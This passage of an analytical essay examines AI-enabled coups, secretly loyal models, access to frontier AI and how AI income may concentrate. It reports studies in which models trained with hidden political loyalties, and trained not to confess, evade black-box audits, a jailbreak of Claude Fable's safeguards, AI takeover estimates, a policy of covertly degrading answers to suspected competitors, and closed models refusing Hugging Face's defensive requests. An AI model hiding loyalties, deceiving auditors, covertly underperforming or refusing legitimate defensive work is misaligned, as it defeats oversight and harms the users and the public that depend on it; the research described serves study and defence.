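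The report's scenario of a company secretly building its own robot army is weaker. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could design and manufacture the robots, leaving no workers to report it. They cite Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 after companies scale up production. But that would require factories, motors, metals and a great deal of electricity, which the company would have to buy from outsiders. As with a large data centre, the company could probably hide the purpose of the factories more easily than the factories themselves.

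### Rivals, dissent and machines that refuse

The leading companies' public models are still close in capability, so many people can use something nearly as good as the best. Forethought accepts that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same powerful AI. But it expects access to narrow, because the cost of training keeps rising, whoever automates AI research first gains an advantage, and a government might merge the projects. Even without a merger, the public gets each model late and with its most dangerous abilities restricted.

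AI companies are now closely matched, which is evidence against an imminent coup, but that might not last if progress accelerates. At a one-month doubling time, rivals three months apart would differ by a factor of eight. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* forecasts that one company will more likely than not pull ahead of all the others, though the companies' record of overtaking one another counts against this. Competitors also have no duty to defend a parliament, and would help mainly by supplying good AI to the courts, journalists and officials who might defend it.

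Employees can object, resign or speak out. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on September 8, 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Kokotajlo responded that even if the companies learned to control superintelligent AI, it would be "obedient to the commands and values of a tiny handful of people". Staff dissent still matters because people do much of the research and know what their colleagues are doing. If AI took over that work, a company could lose a dissenter without losing any output, and fewer people would know enough to dissent.

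The AI might refuse to help a group seize power. Developers could train it to obey the law, much as many armies require soldiers to disobey plainly illegal orders. Forethought supports such training but gives several reasons not to rely on it. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the law is on their side, and a model might not have the information to decide between them. Leaders can also demand obedience in the name of military readiness, and developers may keep versions that rarely refuse for internal use.

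The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has since made it clearer why training a model to refuse a coup is politically difficult. The appeals court counted Claude's refusals against the company. A developer that trained its model this way would have to convince a military customer that the model would not also refuse at the wrong moment in battle.

Machines also differ from people in how they refuse orders. Ten thousand soldiers each decide more or less separately whether to obey, and a plotter can't know all their decisions in advance. Ten thousand copies of one model will tend to respond alike, so a good safeguard would stop all of them, but a flaw in it would affect them all.

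A would-be dictator needs AI that obeys, so unreliable AI could deter a coup, but only if the plotter recognises the problem. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that AI agents could try to overthrow a government on their own account as early as 2027, and might succeed. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. If he is right, a plotter has good reason to fear that his own AI will turn on him. But Forethought points out that a leader could stage a coup with AI that only seemed obedient, and lose power to it afterwards.

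### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

People can challenge an AI's loyalties if they know about them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that public scrutiny and market pressure may deal with biases that a developer has written into a model's published rules, but that hidden biases need technical defences. Researchers have begun to test those defences by planting secrets in models and seeing whether auditors can find them.

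*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes three open-weight models, with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, that each had a secret loyalty to one politician. The models behaved like normal assistants in ordinary conversation, but if a user held extreme views that would help the politician, they encouraged the user to act on those views. This encouragement appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition, in no more than 2.5% of similar ones that did not, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

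The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. Their knowledge ranged across five levels, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing both the politician and the condition. For each combination of model, test and level, Lamerton and Roger collected 30 answers to fixed prompts.

| What the auditors knew | What the fixed tests found |
| --- | --- |
| That models can have hidden objectives | Nothing |
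| That models can have secret loyalties | Nothing |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | Nothing |
| The politician | The loyalty, in at most 17% of answers |

Auditors with full knowledge only had to confirm what they already knew, so the exercise was no longer really an audit. Petri, an AI tool that holds conversations with the model under test, did not reliably tell loyal models from ordinary ones until it had that knowledge. Even then, the smallest loyal model showed the behaviour in 40% of Petri's conversations, while the same model without the loyalty training gave answers that looked loyal in 70%.

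The 17% figure is a rate per answer. Five of 30 answers from one model revealed its loyalty, while the untrained models gave no such answers. An auditor who saw those five would have good reason to investigate, even though the other 25 did not reveal the loyalty. The statement in *A research agenda for secret loyalties* that direct questioning never worked is therefore true only for auditors who did not know whom the model served, and guessing the right person is much of the problem.

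Auditors may be able to check an AI for secret loyalty to each person it might plausibly serve. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 especially plausible candidates, chiefly senior officials and AI executives, and between 500 and 2,000 if you include every insider with access to training. Lamerton and Roger are more pessimistic, because auditors would have to test each name with each condition that might trigger the loyalty. At 20 conversations per pair, testing 25 names with 40 conditions takes 20,000 conversations, which a large laboratory could automate, but testing 2,000 names takes 1.6 million. The search would also miss any condition that the auditors hadn't thought of.

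Checking the training data worked better. A small Claude model rated 100 examples from each of several datasets for how worrying they looked. When 12.5% of the data taught the loyalty, five of the seven examples with the top rating were loyalty examples. When about 3% did, one of the three top-rated examples was. On average, the first sample would contain about 12 loyalty examples and the second three, so the model probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them, though auditors need only one to start asking questions.

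An auditor can do this only with access to the data, which the suspect may control. Other research suggests that training data can carry a hidden trait without looking suspicious. The results show that a model can pass common tests while hiding something. Because the models were fairly small and their loyalties narrow, the results do not show how well anyone could hide a broad loyalty in a frontier model.

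In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a wider range of secrets. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a particular country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts.

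Those averages include obvious habits as well as subtle loyalties, so they aren't detection rates for secret loyalties. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, and the best tool's advantage largely disappeared on the hardest models. Looking inside the models helped with some of the easier cases but did worse overall than the best forms of questioning. This is disappointing for those who, like Lamerton and Roger, hope that inspecting a model's internals will succeed where conversation fails.

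Human auditors have done better in at least one exercise. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams who did not know the aim to investigate. Three found it. The fourth could not examine the model's weights or training data, which again suggests that access matters at least as much as ingenuity.

### Safeguards

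Forethought wants developers to write rules against helping with coups into the documents that govern how models behave. The rules would tell models to follow the law, refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty, and avoid serving a party's interests when they work for the government. Forethought also wants control of military AI spread among several officers, perhaps with courts able to veto an order, so that no one person could direct enough machines to seize the state. It suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. It also wants these weapons to have an off-switch that humans control and that does not depend on the model's judgement.

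Audits would help to show whether the models follow those rules. The report recommends giving independent auditors access to the models' internals, the training data and code, and records of how the code changed. In practice auditors have less access; METR's first agreement with OpenAI, for example, covers one selected training run. Security rules also can't protect a company against its chief executive if the chief executive can waive them. The report calls for security that binds even the most senior executives, with different teams responsible for different stages of training and several people reviewing each change to the code.

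Governments should also buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 10% chance of supplying a secretly loyal model. A government that uses all three has a 27% chance of having at least one such model, compared with 10% if it uses one. But the chance that all three models are secretly loyal is only 0.1%, so there would almost always be one without a secret loyalty to check the others. The risks would not be independent if all three companies used one laboratory's AI to design their systems. A single secret loyalty could then spread to all of them, so Forethought wants suppliers that rely on different AI projects.

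It recommends different levels of access for different dangers. AI that is good at strategy should generally be public, so that one group is less likely to gain an overwhelming advantage. People who defend important computer systems should get AI with hacking abilities before others do. AI that designs weapons should not be widely available, and several government bodies should oversee it. These recommendations are a compromise between Joy's fear that too many people will have dangerous knowledge and Kaczynski's fear that too few will. Auditors, opposition legislators and several company teams could have access to a model without it being available to everyone, including terrorists.

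A powerful leader could remove the safeguards before using the AI. Davidson and his co-authors reply that some safeguards would be hard for one person to remove, that many people seize power only when an easy opportunity appears, and that today's leaders have reason to support protections while none of them knows who will be ahead later. The point about opportunity seems strongest, because a rule that makes a coup slower and more visible may deter someone who would have taken power if it had required only a few instructions to a machine.

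The point about removal has held up less well. The 2025 paper argued that governments could not unilaterally change the terms on which they buy AI. In 2026 the Pentagon could not unilaterally change Anthropic's terms, but it excluded the company and found suppliers that did not insist on the same limits. A contractual safeguard will be fragile unless other suppliers adopt it or the legislature makes it law.

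### Fear of a coup as an excuse

A leader could also use the danger of an AI-enabled coup to justify taking control. In Turkey, a real coup attempt helped President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan weaken the checks on his office. After part of the army tried to overthrow him in July 2016, his government ruled under a state of emergency for two years and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. In 2017 voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that greatly increased the president's powers.

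Because a secret loyalty need not be visible, a president could claim that a company had hidden one in its models, classify the evidence and take over the laboratory to protect the public. Passing an audit would not prove the company's innocence, because audits miss so much. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic might have a back door into military models only after the company went to court, where officials had to defend what they said.

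*We're all going to die?* describes a related argument by the political scientist Nathan Sears that treating threats to human survival as matters of national security can make them worse. Sears was not writing about coups, but national-security powers would be a particular problem here because they tend to increase secrecy and strengthen the executive, which is one of the likeliest sources of a coup.

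The objection is stronger against some safeguards than others. A president who cites the risk of a coup to gain sole control of frontier AI is seeking the arrangement Forethought considers most dangerous, and Forethought advises against centralising development unless other risks make it necessary. Rules that require several suppliers, or let courts veto orders to military AI, would also bind the president. Forethought's proposals for more government oversight are easier to abuse, so it wants the legislature involved, with members of every major party able to see the auditors' findings. An accusation against a company should go to people who would not gain control of its models if the accusation proved true.

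## Would the public get access and a share of the gains?

A small group could keep most of what AI produces without staging a coup or breaking any law. The public would benefit fully only if people had permission to use the best systems, enough compute to use them well, and a share of the income they generate.

People often use "access" to cover a model's weights, the chips to run it, control over its use and a share of its income, but a person can have one of these without the others. Anyone may download Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips for running them. A Claude subscriber can use Anthropic's chips instead, but only for tasks that Anthropic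 allows. Neither user receives any income from these models unless they own part of a company that earns it.

### Kurzweil and falling prices

Ray Kurzweil thinks that brain enhancements will become available to everyone without any special effort. When CNNMoney asked him whether they would be only for the rich, he compared them with mobile phones. Afflictor's *Nanobots Will Be Available To Everyone* quotes his reply that only the rich have such things "at a point in time when they don't work". He said that by the time manufacturers have perfected a product, they are making it for everyone. In a talk reproduced on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that the price of information technology falls by 50% a year.

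The price of AI of a fixed quality has fallen even faster. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that running a model about as good as GPT-4 cost $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs $0.40 now. That is a fiftyfold fall, or about 73% a year, compared with the eightfold fall expected at Kurzweil's rate.

The best AI has not become cheap in the same way. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, twice what GPT-4-level work cost three years ago, though the two prices may not be strictly comparable because output usually costs more than input. Difficult work also takes many tokens, so OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would have cost an outsider roughly $5.2 million at Astra's price. If that price also fell fiftyfold in three years, the same work would still cost about $100,000, and the companies with the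 most chips would have moved on to harder problems.

Falling prices also help only people who have money to spend. Solman (2012), who answered economic questions for the American broadcaster PBS, heard from a reader whose neighbour had a nerve disease, had no health insurance and could not afford a smartphone. Solman replied that Kurzweil knew about the divide but expected technology to narrow it. Kurzweil was largely right about phones, but a cheaper phone or chatbot would not have covered the neighbour's medical bills.

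### How far behind are the models that anyone can download?

Open-weight models are the public's best protection against losing access to AI, because developers cannot withdraw them once released. Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, or 8 points on its capabilities index. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Requiring the open model to score higher than the closed one increased the lag to six months. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

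The true gap is probably wider, because Epoch can only score released models and some developers of open models seem to tune them for well-known public tests. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compares results from 17 sets of tests and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on the private ones. It warns that some outside firms may run open models badly, which would make the lag on private tests look too large.

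The lag also changes from week to week. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka's index puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Fable 5.1, but Zvi wrote two weeks after its release that there was still no open model in Fable's class.

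Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more optimistic. It puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones and calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, since Epoch found the gap growing slightly and Mozilla's technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

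Even a four-month lag could matter a lot if progress speeds up. If capability doubled every month, a leader four months ahead would be 16 times as capable as its rival. Some gains also go entirely to whoever arrives first, such as a patent or the profit from a trade that nobody else has spotted. An open model may be good enough to find the same opportunity four months later, but by then someone else will have taken it.

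People who run a model on their own equipment are further behind than these figures suggest. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scores about 10 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best for a single chip scores about 23 points below. Most people who use a large open model therefore rent somebody else's chips. They can choose between providers, which is an advantage over having to deal with the developer, but they still have to pay for the computing.

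The public also depends on a few companies, mostly Chinese, continuing to give their model weights away. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that companies are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model. Meta has moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and K3, and Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest model. Training a model is expensive, and it is hard to earn much from one that customers can run without paying.

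Use of AI has spread much further than the income from it. By late 2025, open-weight models processed nearly a third of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to hundreds of models. But Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed providers took 96% of OpenRouter's model revenue between May and September that year. The low revenue from open models partly benefits users, who kept the money they didn't spend.

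### Access by permission

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, instead of putting the model on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and the programme was meant to let defenders repair important systems before attackers had anything comparable.

On June 9 Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, but Mythos lacks some of the safeguards. The public therefore got the newest model at the same time as the small group, but could not use some of its abilities.

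Three days later the public lost access altogether. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, which let them get it to identify certain software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker might exploit one. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the US government responded by ordering Anthropic to block every foreign national. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. National Law Review calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

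Anthropic restored Fable on July 1, after a suspension of nearly three weeks, with a new filter that detects requests like those in the Amazon report and sends them to an older model. The company says the filter stops the technique in more than 99% of tests. It also objected that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. If so, the suspension deprived the public of a useful product while attackers could still find those weaknesses with other models.

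Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models* reports that the government let more than 100 trusted companies and institutions, including several Fortune 500 firms, return to Mythos 5 before the public got Fable back. Users abroad had little say, and Washington's order cut off Indian companies only days after Anthropic had begun to offer them early access.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction within one model. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, the public version refused advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the full cyber functions. The safety case for such limits is strong, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness that defenders have not repaired.

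But safeguards can also stop the defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, @IT reports, closed frontier models refused Hugging Face's requests for help, so it had to use GLM, a Chinese open-weight model without those restrictions. GLM was probably weaker than the model the agents used.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, criticises restricted access more broadly. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where the best scientists can do advanced work only by joining one of a few secretive companies. One of his examples is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen Claude's answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects more to the company's assumption that it was entitled to set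 such a policy than to the policy itself.

He accepts some limits on openness. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, its own compute and access to the best models, though he concedes that it could not match the largest companies' budgets. This would help independent researchers study frontier models and find their faults. It would not settle who else should have a model that can hack into a bank, and somebody would still have to decide which researchers to trust. Restricting a dangerous ability can be sensible, but the seller need not be the one who chooses the users. His complaint would be much weaker if that choice followed published rules and people could appeal against it.

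### Why the gains could go to owners

Even if everyone could use excellent AI cheaply, most of the income might go to the people who own it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think that the need for workers limited machine owners' share of the economy in the past, but will stop doing so once machines can do the workers' jobs. Economists had cited this limit as an objection to Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate. They reasoned that a machine is worth less without someone to operate it, so as machines become plentiful and workers scarce, wages rise and the return on further machines falls.

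Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily machines can replace workers. In a standard model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to (K ÷ L)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Suppose labour receives 60% of all income, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls from 40% to about 6%. If σ is 2, it rises to about 68%. Most estimates from past data are below one, but nobody knows what σ would be in an economy with AI that could do almost any job.

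A change in labour's share of income matters because ownership of capital is more concentrated than earnings. Suppose the richest tenth of people receive 67% of capital income and 30% of wages. When labour's share is 60%, they receive 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 67%, or about 45% of all income. If labour's share falls to 10%, they receive 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 67%, or about 63%, even if the distribution of ownership stays the same.

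The other nine-tenths' share of income would fall from 55% to 37%. Total income would have to grow by half to bring their average income back to where it started, which would take about 14 years at 3% a year. But many people live on wages alone. For total wages to return to their starting level, total income would have to grow sixfold. That would take about 61 years at 3% a year, or about seven if AI raised growth to 30%.

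The example may also be too mild, because it holds ownership fixed. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to own a growing share of capital, since they can save more of their income and often get better returns.

Labour's share might not fall so far. People may go on paying for human nurses, teachers and musicians even when machines are as good, much as they still watch human chess players. If machines make everything else cheap, people could spend much of their money on the few things that only humans can provide. And as long as any essential task needs a person, the people who do it could become very well paid. These objections are convincing for AI that automates most work, but they become weaker as fewer tasks remain, because those tasks can't employ everyone unless somebody can pay the wages.

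Competition might also keep AI companies from making much profit. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes investors' fear that capable open models will turn AI into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' margins. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of almost $17 billion. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Much of what customers pay for Claude therefore goes to the owners of chips and data centres.

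If competition continues, users will gain from low prices, as Kurzweil expects. The profits may then go to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as chip factories, power stations and land. Competition among AI companies could determine which owners become rich, but it would not provide an income to people who own nothing and can no longer sell their labour.

### Why voters might not be able to take a share

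In a democracy, people who lost their wages could vote to tax the owners of AI, but *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that this might not be enough. It compares AI to oil in countries whose governments depend on oil revenue. Such a government does not need a productive population to tax, so it has less reason to provide good schools or listen to complaints. If AI did most of the work, governments everywhere might be in the same position.

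The change could start with ordinary business decisions. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff, then to replace people further up. As wages fell, the state would collect less tax from workers and more from a few AI companies, whose owners it would have to keep happy. Citizens would still have votes, but they would lose the power they have because employers and the state need them. The Berlin strikers of 1920 could stop Kapp because they ran the power stations, but a strike would achieve nothing if machines already did the strikers' work.

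Drago and Laine acknowledge that the comparison with oil has exceptions. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remained one. Some researchers doubt that the curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as they grew more dependent on oil. Yet even oil states need people to work as soldiers, officials and shopkeepers. An economy run by AI might not, so the danger may be greater than it is in oil states.

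Oil-rich countries also show that people can be materially comfortable without having much political power. Citizens of Qatar and Kuwait receive generous benefits but have far less say over their governments than Norwegians do. An elite that controlled AI could be equally generous, and many people might accept the arrangement. They would then depend on the elite staying generous, which is roughly what Kaczynski imagined would happen under a soft-hearted elite.

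*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument beyond the economy. It argues that companies, governments and culture have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. A company needs customers and employees, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over these roles, each institution could drift away from what people want, and the changes would reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on influencing politics, and politicians could then remove rules that protected human jobs.

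The owners might also lose power. A company whose directors insisted on understanding every decision could lose to one that let its AI decide, so the directors would have to give up control to keep their position. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, an elite might monopolise AI for a time but end up with little control over its many assets.

One objection is that AI could serve citizens as well as companies. Someone with a loyal and capable AI adviser could understand legislation, detect propaganda and organise with others far better than voters can today. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that giving everyone a loyal AI doesn't remove the competition that punishes anyone who holds back. Their argument is strongest where rivals such as companies or armies have to keep up with each other, and weaker inside a country that can make one law for everyone. They also give no good reason to expect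 the process to finish by any particular date, so there may be time to notice it and respond. Even so, both accounts imply that people could more easily secure a share of the gains while their work is still needed.

### Four ways to share the income

Suppose that, in the earlier example with labour's share at 10%, the government taxes all capital income at a rate t and divides the revenue equally among everyone. The richest tenth would pay 60.3% × t of total income in tax and get back a tenth of the revenue, or 9% × t. Their share would return to 45% when t is about 36%. This ignores existing taxes and assumes that owners keep investing as before.

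| Method | What would return the richest tenth to 45% | Who has to act | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxation | A 36% tax on capital income, with equal payments to everyone | Legislatures, preferably in several countries | Owners move their capital abroad or persuade politicians to lower the tax |
| Public ownership | A public fund that takes over 36% of every owner's capital and pays its income out equally | A legislature | A government spends the fund or uses its shares to control companies |
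| Windfall commitments | Company payments equal to 36% of capital income, shared equally | The companies | They change the promise before much money is due |
| Wider shareholding | A fall in the richest tenth's share of capital income from 67% to 46% | Savers, employers or a government that gives shares away | People without savings can't buy shares, or soon have to sell them |

Governments can tax the income from AI without a new kind of institution, and can change the rate as they learn how large that income is. But companies can move their data centres and headquarters, so Trammell and Patel favour a global progressive tax on capital. Countries have already struggled to agree on a minimum tax for large companies, and a global capital tax would probably be harder. A country with most of the world's frontier data centres could act alone more easily than one that only buys AI services from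 abroad.

Governments could set up a public fund without nationalising AI companies. Alaska put part of its oil revenue into a fund in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, including $1,000 each in 2025. The payments are popular enough to be hard to abolish, though politicians often argue over their size. Governments could also ask for shares in return for subsidies, as the United States did when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Buying shares at the market price would be much more expensive. At the price of its November share sale, 36% of Anthropic would have cost about $540 billion.

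Under a windfall commitment, a company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) suggests that the share given away should rise as the company's profits grow relative to world output. Such a promise costs little when the company makes it, because few companies expect to earn that much. But the company has the most reason to escape the promise once its profits are that large.

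Companies can change their plans for sharing gains with the public, as OpenAI did. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. A reorganisation in 2025 removed the cap and left the nonprofit's successor, the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rose steeply. The foundation may do better under the new terms if OpenAI is merely very successful, but the public would probably have got far more under the old terms if OpenAI came to earn a large part of the world's income.

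Personal pledges have similar limits. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all of Anthropic's founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) valued that stake at roughly $150 billion at the offer price. The pledge would therefore send about $120 billion to charity, but the founders would decide who received it.

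### What Anthropic's flotation changed

Ordinary investors had no easy way to buy shares in Anthropic until November 19, 2026, when the shares began trading on the Nasdaq after the largest initial public offering on record. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they opened 34% above the offer price of $83 and closed 17% above it. British savers could apply for shares at the offer price through a separate retail scheme, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic, Claude Maker, Goes Public After Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

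Anthropic's flotation spread ownership only a little. The company and its founders sold about 980 million shares, or roughly 5% of the company, counting all the shares that employees and others have a right to receive. Amazon and Google each kept a stake worth more than $100 billion. Anthropic may soon join the Nasdaq-100, which would put its shares into many pension and index funds, so some people would own a little of it without choosing to. But those funds pay people in proportion to their savings, and the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the country's shares.

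The share sale also gave the new owners almost no control. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains that one special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes. Another lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, elect four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote either. This may protect Anthropic from investors who want it to spend less on safety, but it does not change who controls access to Mythos. The public did gain some information, since the company had to disclose its losses and spending commitments to sell the shares.

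Shares would replace wages only for people who could afford a great many of them. At a return of 4% a year, replacing a $50,000 salary would take $1.25 million of capital. For $1,000 invested in Anthropic at the offer price to reach that amount, it would have to grow 1,250-fold, which would make the company worth almost $1,900 trillion, several times all the private wealth in the world today.

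## Could elites suppress the technology instead of using it?

Rulers have sometimes blocked inventions that would have made them richer, because they expected to lose power if the inventions spread. An elite that owned most of the AI companies could have the same reason to stop AI, even though it would grow richer as the technology spread.

### Why a ruler might refuse to get richer

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that a group in power should fear a new technology mainly when it threatens the group's hold on office, which the paper calls the political replacement effect. The usual explanation for this kind of resistance is lost income, as when a guild opposes a machine that undercuts its members. The paper objects that a group that kept its political power could tax the winners and compensate itself.

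In a simplified form of their model, a ruler permits an innovation when it adds more to his income than the value of office multiplied by the increase in his chance of losing it. If office is worth 100 and the innovation would add 10 to his income, he blocks it when it raises his chance of losing office by more than 10 percentage points. The country might gain far more than 10, but nobody can reliably promise to compensate him for losing office, because he could not force his successors to pay.

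In the full model, citizens can also remove a ruler for keeping them poor. The innovation multiplies output by α. The ruler's advantage over challengers is μ if he allows the innovation and γμ if he blocks it, where γ is at least 1 because change unsettles his position. His chance of staying in office is ½ + μ if he allows it and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks it, with both chances kept between 0 and 1. He allows it if α times the first chance is at least as large as the second. The table shows three rulers when γ is 3 and α is 1.1, which makes office worth 110 with the innovation and 100 without it.

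| Ruler | μ | Chance of staying if he allows it | Chance of staying if he blocks it | Expected value of each choice | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure | 0 | 50% | 40% | 55 or 40 | Allow |
| Fairly secure | 0.35 | 85% | 100% | 93.5 or 100 | Block |
| Entrenched | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 110 or 100 | Allow |

A ruler benefits from blocking an innovation only at intermediate levels of political competition, where he is safe as long as nothing changes but might lose office if the innovation goes ahead. An insecure ruler allows it because citizens would otherwise be even more likely to replace him. An entrenched ruler also allows it, because he can't lose office and gains the extra income.

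A foreign threat makes blocking less attractive, because a backward country is easier to invade. Suppose the fairly secure ruler would have a 50% chance of surviving such a threat if he blocked the innovation and a 55% chance if he allowed it. Blocking is then worth 50 to him and allowing it about 51.4, so he now allows it.

### Railways and revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret the uneven spread of industry in the nineteenth century. In Russia under Tsar Nicholas I (1825–1855), officials feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities and that railways would help them move around. In Austria, Emperor Francis I's government opposed large factories, and he refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Austria got its first only after he died in 1835. On a scale where Britain's industrial output per person in 1900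 is 100, output per person in 1913 was 115 in Britain and 85 in Germany, but only 32 in Austria-Hungary and 20 in Russia.

Russia changed course after it lost the Crimean War in 1856. Alexander II freed the serfs and built railways on a large scale, largely for defensive reasons. The old fears of industrialisation turned out to be reasonable, since it brought unrest in the cities and, in 1905, a revolution. The landed elites of Britain and Germany were more secure and resisted industrialisation less.

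The history fits the model imperfectly. Russia built at least two railway lines under Nicholas, who personally ordered the one from St Petersburg to Moscow, but Acemoglu and Robinson repeat a claim that it built only one. They call their own interpretation speculative. It is hard to measure how secure a ruler felt without looking at what he did, so it is easy to fit the theory to a case afterwards.

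The model's most doubtful assumption for AI is that an innovation never strengthens a ruler's position. That was reasonable for railways, but AI that replaced soldiers and officials could make a ruler much harder to remove. He would then want the technology for himself and block only other people's use of it. The United States and China also fear each other's progress, which in the model is a reason to innovate. President Trump has urged companies to keep developing AI so that America stays ahead of China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’*.

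### Buying a project to end it

A company can suppress a rival's invention by buying it. Suppose a start-up needs to spend 30 to finish a drug that would earn 60, of which 50 would come from customers of an established company's drug. If the start-up finished it, the start-up would make 30 and the established company would lose 50. If the established company bought the project and finished it, it would spend 30 to add only 10 to its revenue, a loss of 20 before counting the purchase price. It can therefore buy the project for any price between 30 and 50 and abandon the drug, and both companies will be better off.

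Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for such deals by tracking more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies before and after any change of owner. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease in the same way. Buyers with an overlap were 23.4% less likely to continue developing the acquired project than buyers without one, although the two groups of projects had progressed similarly before the purchase.

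The difference was concentrated where the buyer had few competitors and its own patent was far from expiring. Overlapping purchases also clustered just below the price at which companies must notify US competition authorities. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether buyers had wanted the start-ups' scientists, but only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer, and they became no more productive there. They conservatively estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions were "killer acquisitions", or about 46 to 63 a year. The effect on society is still unclear, because the hope of selling to a large company may encourage people to start projects.

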